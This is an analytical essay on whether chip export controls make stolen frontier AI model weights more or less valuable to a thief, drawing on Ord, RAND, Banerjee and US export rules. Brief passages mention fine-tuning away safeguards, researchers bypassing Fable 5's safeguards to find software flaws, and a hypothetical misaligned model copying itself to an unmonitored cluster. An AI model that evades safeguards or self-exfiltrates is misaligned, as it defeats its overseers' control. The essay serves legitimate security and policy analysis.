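# How chip export controls change the value of stolen frontier model weights

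## What a thief gains from stolen weights, and where chips come in

Model weights are the numbers that store what an artificial intelligence (AI) model has learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission, so most developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, keep the weights secret. Running a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China and some other states. A thief there who copied the weights of a leading American model would have a finished product but lack much of the hardware needed to use it.

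Analysts disagree about how a shortage of chips changes the value of stolen weights. Some think it makes the theft worth less, because the thief can run the model less. Others think it makes the theft worth more, because a thief short of chips could not have trained anything as good. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on what the thief wants the model for and what else the thief could have used.

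### Weights, training and inference

Today's models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A weight is the strength of one connection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. When the developer stops training, the weights stay fixed and are stored as a file. The research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect such files, put the size of frontier models at terabytes.

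Most of this work, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer then refines the model, partly by fine-tuning, a short additional training that adapts existing weights to a new purpose, such as reading X-rays. Fine-tuning and similar refinements typically need much less compute than pre-training, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Compute is the computing work that chips supply, measured in operations or in chips multiplied by the time they run.

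Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Each answer uses very little compute compared with a training run, but widely used services produce so many answers that most AI compute already went to inference in 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues. Newer models also work through long chains of intermediate steps before they reply, which raises the compute needed for each answer. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the compute needed to train it, but still needs compute to run it, in an amount that grows with use.

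### What chip controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, requires a licence to ship listed goods to listed destinations. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the first round covered the advanced chips used to train and operate AI models, and the equipment for making them. The rules target data-centre hardware and leave out gaming chips. Later rounds added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. On 19 November 2026, a new rule closed off much of the rental market. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting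 GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to supply significant compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies there.

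The November rule also formally removed the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025, leaving a system built around hardware.

The same chips can usually train or run a model, so a shortage affects both, though not necessarily equally. Lennart Heim, who studies compute policy at RAND, argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that limits on high-bandwidth memory probably hinder running models more than training them, because running a model depends more on memory. A thief's country could be able to train a good model but not serve it widely, or the reverse.

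### What the file contains, and what it lacks

Heim, in the same interview, called the theft of weights "a shortcut". Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but it produces a file, and whoever gets that file can reduce or even avoid the need for those chips. According to RAND, the weights combine everything expensive about a model: the compute, the training data, and the improvements in method. RAND says a thief who has them needs only compute for inference and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections that the designers fixed before training. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Architecture is also hard to guard, since many employees must know it and an engineer can memorize it.

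RAND's figures are dated, but they show how the costs of training and running a model compare. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reportedly cost $78 million. Running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so $78 million would have bought over 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief who wanted a few thousand long documents would have avoided nearly all the cost of having such a model, but one who wanted to give a hundred million people a thousand tokens each per day would have spent another $78 million on inference within about five months.

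Unlike a paying customer, a thief can query the model without the provider watching and can fine-tune it, which can remove the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. The thief can also train another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Rivals can distill a model through a paid service too, but the provider can monitor them and cut them off.

Sastry and colleagues list the inputs to AI as data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Developers use all four to produce weights, but the weights include none of them. The thief does not get the training data, the training code, or the staff who know why the developer made one choice and abandoned another. The thief also does not get the working product around the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface, web access, filters and links to other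 software. Models that act as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, also depend on surrounding software for planning, memory and tool use. The thief has to build or borrow all of this surrounding software.

A competent thief can still use the model despite these gaps. Most open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are released without the training code or data, and people all over the world run and adapt them anyway. The gaps matter more for building the next model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief can replicate a model's capabilities while "bypassing the underlying research entirely". That is right about the stolen model but wrong, or at least unproven, about its successor. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee thinks the weights reveal the architecture and little else of use to researchers. He makes an exception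 for models trained on their developer's internal documents, because a thief could try to get trade secrets by asking the model for them. He adds, sensibly, that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of those secrets already.

It is uncertain how much the missing know-how slows a thief down. Heim drew a comparison with ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. Stolen blueprints are not enough to build those machines, he argued, because technicians learn the work by doing it alongside someone who already knows how. He suspected that such unwritten knowledge matters less in AI, a much younger field.

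Stolen weights don't come with the chips needed to run them. Sastry and colleagues describe trained models as non-rivalrous, an economist's term for goods that one person can use without leaving less for others. A developer whose weights have leaked still has them, and a thief can copy them a thousand times for next to nothing. But each copy needs hardware to run, and chips are rivalrous physical objects that can't be copied like weights.

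### The gain from theft

It is tempting to price stolen weights at what the developer paid to train them. But a thief with no use for the model has gained nothing, however much the training cost, and the same goes for a thief who could have had something just as good by legal means. The better measure is a difference:

gain from theft = value of using the stolen model − value of using the best alternative

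with the thief's own chips in both terms. The best alternative is the best model the thief could use without stealing. It might be a model trained at home, and then the training run eats up some of the chips that would otherwise be doing useful work. It might be a free download, or a model distilled from a rival's paid service. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a laboratory short of compute to make better use of what it has: find better methods and data faster than its rivals do, copy their innovations, or train on the outputs of their models. Only the first could carry it past the leaders. For the present purpose catching up is enough, because every step closer improves the alternative and makes the theft less worthwhile. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent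 benchmarks.

People who assess the dangers of open-weight releases ask about "marginal risk", the harm that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies make possible. A thief's gain can be measured the same way, as the benefit that stolen weights add to what the thief could do without them.

The formula leaves out the cost of the break-in and the diplomatic damage if the theft is discovered. It also leaves out resale, though a state buying the weights would have to make the same calculation with its own chips and alternatives. For this reason, Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would sell for much while open models stay only a couple of months behind.

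If the thief has fewer chips, both terms of the formula shrink. The thief can do less work with the stolen model, which lowers the gain (the use effect). The best alternative also gets worse, because the thief has fewer chips to run it on and may no longer be able to train a good model, which raises the gain (the replacement effect). Overall, the gain rises only if the alternative loses more value than the stolen model does.

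### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers throughout to make the two effects easier to see.

In this example, a model's value is its quality multiplied by the chips the thief has in use. The stolen model has a quality of 1, and a free open-weight model has a quality of 0.5. Training a model as good as the stolen one takes 40 units of chips. The thief has 100 units before the controls and 30 after.

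Suppose first that every unit of use adds value, as it might for a country that wants AI throughout its economy. With 100 units, the stolen model yields 100. Without the theft, the thief's best option is to use 40 units for training and run the resulting model on the other 60, which yields 60, compared with 50 from the open model. The theft is therefore worth 40. With 30 units, the stolen model yields 30. That is too few units to train a model, so without the theft the thief would use the open model and get 15, which makes the theft worth 15. The two effects of having fewer units are that the stolen model yields 70 less and the alternative yields 45 less, so the gain from theft falls by 25.

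Yet the theft helps a thief proportionally more under controls, because the stolen model is now twice as good as the alternative, up from 1.67 times as good before.

Suppose instead that only the first 20 units of use add value, perhaps because the thief is an intelligence service with one narrow job for the model. A thief with 100 units can train an equal model and run it on 20 of the remaining 60, so the theft is worth nothing. With 30 units, the thief can still get the full 20 from the stolen model, but only 10 from the open model. The theft is then worth 10, entirely because of the controls.

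A better open model shrinks all of these numbers, as the lower half of the table shows.

| Units of use that add value | Quality of open model | Thief's chips | Value of stolen model | Value of best alternative | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 60 (trains its own) | 40 | 1.67 |
| All | 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 15 (open model) | 15 | 2 |
| First 20 | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 20 (trains its own) | 0 | 1 |
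| First 20 | 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 10 (open model) | 10 | 2 |
| All | 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 90 (open model) | 10 | 1.11 |
| All | 0.9 | 30 | 30 | 27 (open model) | 3 | 1.11 |
| First 20 | 0.9 | 100 | 20 | 20 (trains its own) | 0 | 1 |
| First 20 | 0.9 | 30 | 20 | 18 (open model) | 2 | 1.11 |

If the thief would otherwise have trained a model, the theft saves the 40 units that training would have used. If the thief has other uses for every unit, that saving is worth 40 whether the thief has 100 units or 500. If the thief has other uses for only 20 units, the saving is worth nothing to a thief with 60 or more, because the freed chips would sit idle. Below 60, training would have displaced useful work, so the saving has some value.

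When the thief would otherwise have used the open model, the gain from theft is the difference in quality multiplied by the number of units used, so it shrinks as use falls. Suppose the open model has a quality of 0.5. Without the theft, a thief who can use every unit would switch to the open model at 80 units. The gain is a steady 40 above that point and half the thief's number of units below it. A thief who can use only 20 units would switch at 50. That thief's gain rises from zero at 60 units to 10 at 50, stays at 10 down to 20 units, and then falls.

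On this arithmetic, controls can raise the absolute gain only by making home training a worse option for the thief, because the training run displaces other useful work or is impossible. If the thief already relies on open models, tighter controls leave the gain unchanged or lower it. Whether controls have made training that hard for any likely thief is a central empirical question without an obvious answer. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, compares AI chips to factory equipment: a firm with fewer production lines can still turn out one flagship product, but it cannot make many of them or try many new designs. He notes that even American companies have used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with a tenth of the chips may still manage the training run but have too few chips for its other needs.

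The example simplifies by treating quality and quantity as interchangeable, so that two copies of a model of quality 0.5 are worth one copy of a model of quality 1. That may be roughly true for drafting letters, but for a task that only the best model can do, the open model is worth nothing in any quantity. The gain then falls from 40 to 30 when every unit of use adds value, and rises from 0 to 20 when only the first 20 units do. Both results are better for the thief than the figures in the table.

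The example also covers a single period, say a year. A thief with 30 units of chips per year could finish the 40-unit training run in sixteen months, but it would take two years and eight months from the start for that plan to overtake running the open model all along. By then, both frontier and open models would have improved. Training uses a smaller share of the thief's chips over a longer period, but a model's useful life is short, so the share stays large.

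### Three meanings of "value"

When every unit of use adds value, the controls in the example cut the thief's gain from 40 to 15 but raise the ratio from 1.67 to 2. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the controls made the theft more or less valuable, because the answer depends on which measure they use. The literature switches between these two senses of value and also uses another, which concerns the victim.

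The thief's absolute gain is the difference in the formula, 40 or 15. It bears most directly on whether anyone attempts the theft, because a thief would weigh it against the cost and danger of the operation. Banerjee is referring to this gain when he says that frontier weights are worth little "on the margin" if open models are close behind. He considers the most valuable target to be an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. In the formula's terms, such a model has no close substitute and gives the thief a high return from its use.

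The thief's proportional gain is the value of the stolen model divided by the value of the alternative, and it measures how much the thief's AI capability depends on the theft. In the toy example, a thief with 1,000 units of chips, all of them useful, still has an absolute gain of 40 but a proportional gain of only 1.04. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reasons in proportions when he argues that free weights bring relatively little economic benefit once inference makes up most of the cost of running a model at scale. He makes an exception for thieves who need high performance on only a few tasks, like the intelligence service in the example.

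When defenders describe the harm from theft, they usually mean the owner's lost lead. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". A thief's lack of chips protects the commercial part of that lead fairly well. Banerjee points out that a state such as Russia, without the chips or the economies of scale, could not undercut OpenAI by selling access to OpenAI's own model. The strategic part is harder to judge. If the lead is measured by model quality alone, a successful theft erases it immediately, however many chips the thief has. By this measure, controls raise the stakes, because they prevent the thief from training an equal model and so leave the owner with a larger lead to lose. If the thief had plenty of chips and could train such a model, the owner would have little more than a head start to lose.

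Chips still matter after a theft if the lead is measured by how much work each side gets out of its models. Both sides then hold the same model, so the side with more chips can run it proportionally more. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post, argues that even after a state steals a frontier model, the nation with more chips and power for inference might outcompete the other. Heim wrote in 2025 that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, could field proportionally more AI workers even if Chinese models were just as good. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, puts the compute gap at six to seven times in 2027, or twelve with strict enforcement. These figures compare national totals, but a government could use a large part of its chips to run one stolen model, while the American total is divided among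 many companies and uses.

If the owner in the example has 300 units of chips and every unit adds value, then without controls the owner gets five times as much out of AI as the thief before the theft (300 against 60) and three times as much after it. With controls, the owner's advantage is twenty to one before the theft and ten to one after. The theft does proportionally more damage under controls, because it halves the owner's advantage, but the owner is still further ahead than with neither controls nor theft. The advantage can also grow over time. Heim said in the ChinaTalk interview that fewer chips mean fewer experiments, fewer users, less revenue, and fewer AI agents to help with research on the next model. The thief gets only the model as it was on the day of the theft, and the owner goes on to train a successor.

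All of this assumes that the extra use is valuable. If only the first 20 units count for both the owner and the thief, the thief under export controls starts with 10 to the owner's 20. After the theft they are equal, and the owner's other 280 units of chips make no difference.

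## The view that scarce chips make a theft worth less

Stealing a model's weights saves little if most of the model's total cost lies in running it, and a thief with few chips cannot run it much. Some analysts therefore conclude that chip controls are also a partial defence against theft.

### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, made the fullest case for this view in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). News reports had just claimed that leading companies were getting only modest gains from training models much larger than GPT-4, and OpenAI had announced o1, a model that did better on difficult mathematics the longer it reasoned before answering. Ord asked what would change if progress now came mainly from inference.

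Suppose training compute stays at about GPT-4's level while developers use a hundred times more inference on each task. A thief who takes the weights still saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model. Ord estimated that this cost falls about fourfold a year, thanks to better algorithms and cheaper chips. At that rate, a run that cost $78 million, as GPT-4's reportedly did, would cost about $5 million two years later. The thief also has to pay for the extra inference on every task. Theft doesn't reduce the cost of inference, which is most of the total for anyone who wants to use the model as widely as its owner does.

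Chip controls weaken one step of this argument. The fourfold annual fall comes partly from better chips, which a thief under controls may be unable to buy. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the think tank CNAS, says that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. For a thief limited to old chips, the saving from theft would shrink eightfold in two years instead of sixteenfold. Other estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds somewhat faster gains than earlier work did, and a forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a rate far above Ord's. One comment on the post warns that training compute has become a poor measure of cost because reasoning models shift part of the cost to inference,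 which would support Ord's argument.

To compare models that get their ability in different ways, Ord used a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations is given 10,000 times the usual inference compute, an increase of four orders of magnitude, it should perform about as well as one trained with 600 times as much compute. The exponent for the equivalent training compute is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which Ord rounds up to 27. Someone who steals the more heavily trained model gets that performance with the usual inference compute, while someone who steals the less heavily trained one must use 10,000 times as much for each answer to match it.

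The 0.7 is a rough estimate. Ord drew on earlier research in which ten times the inference was often worth between three and ten times the pre-training. That range would put the example anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. He also warned that many methods of using more inference reach a plateau.

Later that year, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he tried to measure how much of reasoning models' improvement comes from longer inference. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that he assumed it was built on. Anthropic had added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. On hard mathematics problems, this raised the score by 6 percentage points when both models reasoned at the same length. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points. On two other tests, longer reasoning accounted for 63%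 and 92% of the gain. The skill of reasoning at length is stored in the weights, so a thief would get it, but would pay up to 30 times as much to run the model whenever it reasoned at length. The comparison covers a single pair of models from one company, and the split may differ for later models.

### What the theft saves at different scales

Ord's appendix gives a formula for the total compute that a model uses over its life, which makes it possible to work out where "large scale" begins:

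total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of answers the model gives, and I the number of tokens it generates for each answer. Ord's rough values for a GPT-4-level model are a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. He leaves out constant factors. N appears in both the training and inference terms, so it cancels out, and inference uses more compute than pre-training once the model has generated more tokens than it was trained on. With a thousand tokens per answer, that takes ten billion answers. A model that uses 100,000 tokens of reasoning per answer reaches that point after a hundred million answers.

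The table applies these values to a thief, ignoring post-training. It gives the share of the total compute that the theft saves.

| Answers the thief needs | 1,000 tokens each | 100,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 99.99% | 99% |
| 100 million | 99% | 50% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 0.01% |

Ord's argument applies to the lower rows. A thief who wants to supply a whole country saves almost nothing by stealing a model of this kind, but a thief with a million questions saves nearly the whole cost, even if the model reasons at length about each one. Ord himself notes that someone with a single question could have the model generate trillions of tokens before the total changed appreciably. Some small uses are also valuable, above all in cybersecurity, where Lohn says the leading models are starting to provide a tactical advantage (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026).

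### How Ord's premises have held up

Ord was describing what would happen if training compute levelled off, but Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Ord's figures for a GPT-4-level model imply about 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to take more than 10²⁶. Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

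Reinforcement learning contributed to this growth, though less than its own rate of increase suggests. In November 2025, Ord estimated in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers had increased the compute used for it about a millionfold, but from such a low base that this had at most doubled total training compute. The first reasoning models had needed only about 1% more training compute than the models they were built on. By Grok 4, according to a chart from xAI, reinforcement learning used as much compute as pre-training. Ord expected that gains requiring little extra compute would end soon after that, because any further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply total training compute several times over. He concluded that most further progress from this kind of training would have to come through longer inference.

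The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Outsiders guess that Anthropic's largest models took around 10²⁷ operations to train, a hundred times the GPT-4 level in Ord's formula. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculating that Mythos took about that many, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ as a probable figure for Mythos 5. But in early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations each, many of them far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported that these included models that had advanced the frontier. A forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that the figure covers reinforcement learning. A reply points out that McCandlish said only "most", so Mythos and Fable,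 Anthropic's strongest lines, could have used more.

Pretraining has also continued to produce better results. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning, has kept falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's record of this loss. More compute can lower it, but so can better data and methods.

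So training compute did not level off for the largest models, whose weights may have taken a hundred times more of it to produce than Ord supposed. This has a smaller effect on his conclusion about mass use, because developers who want to train efficiently usually increase the number of weights and the amount of data together. A hundredfold rise in compute therefore means about ten times as many weights and ten times as much data. The point at which inference compute overtakes pre-training compute depends only on the amount of data, so it moves tenfold, from a hundred million long answers to a billion, or to two billion if reinforcement learning doubles the training compute. A service with a hundred million users would pass two billion after twenty long answers each. However, the absolute saving from stealing the weights is a hundred times larger, and at Ord's rate of fourfold a year, it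 would take more than three years to shrink to its earlier size.

Many other frontier models fit his premise better. By a rough calculation, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about three months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary by Lennart Heim, estimates that Huawei obtained enough chip dies through a proxy company to supply the equivalent of about a million H100s. A large Chinese developer could therefore probably find the compute for such a run. It might still fail to produce an equal model, because Anthropic's methods may get more out of the same number of operations. The theft saves the compute that the thief would have needed using its own methods, which can be much more than the owner used.

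The final training run is also only part of the work behind a model. Epoch AI reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, even Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can copy some of their rivals' innovations. A thief avoids the experiments that went into the stolen model, and Ord's formula does not count that saving. More training compute also does not guarantee more valuable weights. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model had received, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

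Ord's other premise, that the thief faces high inference costs, holds only for a limited time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to reach a score that GPT-5.2 reached in December with 5 million. The reply also questions Ord's figures for reinforcement learning, because he read them off a few points on charts, some of which had no numbers on the horizontal axis.

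A thief would get only part of this fall in cost. Much of it comes from newer models and chips, while the thief has an older model and, under controls, mostly older chips. Better serving software would lower the thief's inference costs, as would distilling the stolen model into a smaller one. But each new downloadable model that does the same work more cheaply gives the thief a better alternative, which reduces the advantage of having the stolen model.

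### Which motives for theft depend on chips

Banerjee considers seven things an attacker might want from stolen weights, and they differ greatly in how many chips they need. Selling public access needs the most, and he argues that a state short of chips could not match the owner's price. He allows an exception for an unreleased model that offers better performance for the money than anything on sale, but even then he expects the owner to release its own best model and win on price.

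The cost of chips supports Banerjee's view. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. But the owner's price has to cover research as well as inference, while a thief's does not have to cover research. If the owner charges twice what it costs to run the model, a thief whose running costs are 60% higher could still undercut it. The owner could cut its price in response, but would then have less income to pay for its next model. In China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access, there is no official American price to beat. In all these cases, the thief's business can grow only as far as its supply of chips allows, so Banerjee's conclusion is more likely to hold for a service on OpenAI's scale than for a small one.

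Selling access would also expose the thief. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspects.

Banerjee imagines a thief stealing an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster and so helps a lagging country leapfrog its rivals. With too few chips, the thief can run fewer copies of the model and fewer of the experiments that those copies propose. AI Futures Project considered a case in which AI enlarges the pool of researchers a thousandfold, each as good as the best humans. Progress sped up only 25 times, because the researchers ran short of compute to test their ideas. The exact number deserves little weight because it comes from a forecast, but a shortage of compute does limit how much extra researchers can speed up progress.

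The other items on the list depend less on the thief's own chips. An attacker might fine-tune away the safeguards and use the model for weapons development, bioterrorism or mass surveillance. Surveillance of a whole population would take a great deal of inference, but a small group seeking help with a weapon would need little. A thief who sells the file to another state, for perhaps $100 million or more, needs no chips, though the buyer does. Activists who publish the weights need none either. Banerjee also lists a misaligned model that copies itself to an unmonitored cluster, where it would still need chips to run. Chip controls on China don't hinder the activists and barely hinder the small group.

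### The lead that chips preserve

Analysts concerned with national power mainly ask how far a theft would let China catch up. Several hold that the United States could have a model stolen and keep most of its advantage, because each side's chip supply determines how many copies it can run.

A hacker also cannot easily take over the owner's chips, as Heim explained in an interview, *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations* (Welch and Schneider, 2023). An intruder might manage to run programs in the owner's data centre, but the owner would notice because its own work would no longer run properly.

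By 2025 Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year, but thought this would matter less than people feared. His commentary for RAND gives the United States 77% of the compute in its comparison and China 12%, so American organisations could still run far more AI workers. Heim was writing about Chinese developers catching up on their own, but a theft would also leave both countries with equally good models and unequal numbers of chips. Egan similarly expects any given capability to spread quickly while leadership stays with whoever has the most compute, partly because companies use their best models and spare chips to develop the next generation.

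In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both algorithmic secrets and finished weights, yet remains three to six months behind the United States through 2028, a gap the group attributes to compute. The scenario is weak evidence because the group assumed that compute drives progress and then found that the side with more compute stayed ahead. It does show that, for scarce chips to make a theft worth less, the owner must keep producing better models faster than the thief can steal them or catch up.

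National totals also overstate the lead that a single developer would keep. In the same scenario, the United States has about five times China's compute, but China puts 10% of the world's total into one national project. The leading American company has 15 to 20%, so its advantage is at most twofold. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues more generally that concentrated compute matters, rather than national totals. It estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. Even so, it judges that China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had around 100,000 chips each.

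Concentrating chips on one project would be even easier with a stolen model. Ord notes that inference can be spread across several data centres much more readily than training, so a government would not have to gather its chips in one place. But it would have to take them from other work, including its own companies' services and training runs. A state could give one project nearly as many copies of the stolen model as an American company runs, but it could not do the same for its whole economy.

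## The view that scarce chips make a theft worth more

A government that wants one excellent model for a few important jobs needs far fewer chips to run it than to train it. If chip controls stop that government from training a comparable model, and nobody offers one to download or rent, it can get the capability only by theft, so stolen weights are worth more to it. The US government accepted most of these premises in January 2025, when it decided to control model weights as well as chips.

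### The diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The bureau argued that weights were the part of a model that other countries could not produce themselves. Architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, but a model without trained weights produces meaningless output. Training advanced weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. Without that many chips, the bureau wrote, countries of concern "will not be able to train their own model weights". On this reasoning, the better the chip controls work, the more these countries need weights trained by others.

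The bureau also thought that weights were easier to lose than chips. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and the bureau saw a greater risk with weights because a thief can send them anywhere instantly. A single loss might give a terrorist group permanent use of all the model's capabilities. The bureau therefore planned to refuse most applications for licences to export these weights, except to 18 partners such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from those places and the United States could store weights in most other countries if they met security conditions.

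The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for performance. It saw no point in controlling smaller models because foreign developers also offered them and companies already stored them around the world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* put the threshold at about ten times the training compute of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so the bureau was targeting the next generation of models.

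The argument also depends heavily on who the thief is. According to CSIS, a company in a country such as India or Poland could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips without a licence. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would need more than four and a half years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The country's whole allowance up to 2027, about 50,000 H100s, could do it in two months if a single project had them all. China got no allowance, but Heim thinks Huawei could make about a million H100 equivalents from its proxy's chip dies, which is far more than "thousands". The bureau was right about what training requires, but that alone doesn't show that China couldn't do it.

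The bureau exempted open-weight models because it knew of none above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, regardless of the compute used to train it. Since anyone could download the better model, people seeking to misuse AI would have "no incentive to divert" the weaker one. The formula for the gain from theft uses the same comparison, so under that formula a closed model only slightly better than the best open one is worth only slightly more to a thief. The rule, however, applied its full controls no matter how small the lead.

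CSIS noticed that the exemption rewarded developers for publishing their weights. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers trained on American chips, but those developers could avoid the controls by publishing the weights. If many had done so, the free alternatives would have improved and stolen weights would have lost value.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it was rescinding the rule. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*, it told officials not to enforce the rule while the text remained in the regulations. The administration complained that the rule had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports. That objection does not address the reasoning about weights.

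### The June 2026 directive

Thirteen months later the same administration put two models under export control without issuing a general rule. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable's safeguards and use it to identify software vulnerabilities.

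Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that other public models could find the same flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models did find them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. On 26 June the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government more early access to test new models.

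The episode showed that Washington can restrict a model as quickly as it can restrict a chip. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security had already used the same kind of single-company letter for some of Nvidia's products. But the law applies more clearly to weights than to access to a model. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and the bureau's opinions since 2009 had held that remote use of software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Harvard Law Review observes that someone who sends a prompt never sees the weights, whereas giving a person the weights probably counts as releasing the technology.

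A licence requirement does little against theft in either case, because only the owner would apply for a licence. The diffusion rule had at least tied exports to security measures, including limits on how fast anyone could extract data from the systems that held the weights. The June directive restricted who could use the models, which may have made the weights more valuable to some foreigners, since customers who had been paying to use the best model had to switch to the next best. That effect hardly matters over 18 days. It would matter more under a permanent ban, though less for China, where Anthropic already did not sell access.

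Controls on a model also stop working once other developers can match it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something that "lives in one place", and notes that Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, released capable open models around the time of the ban. If that is right, the controls protect the owner's lead only until others catch up, and the weights are worth stealing for about the same period.

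### Is inference a negligible cost?

Scarce chips make theft worth more only if the thief still has enough of them to run the model. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center and led its study of how to protect weights, thinks this requirement is minor. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nevo said that a thief avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars in costs, and probably much more once talent and infrastructure are included. Nevo said running the model then takes some compute, "but it's negligible", and called the thief's other needs "fairly small potatoes".

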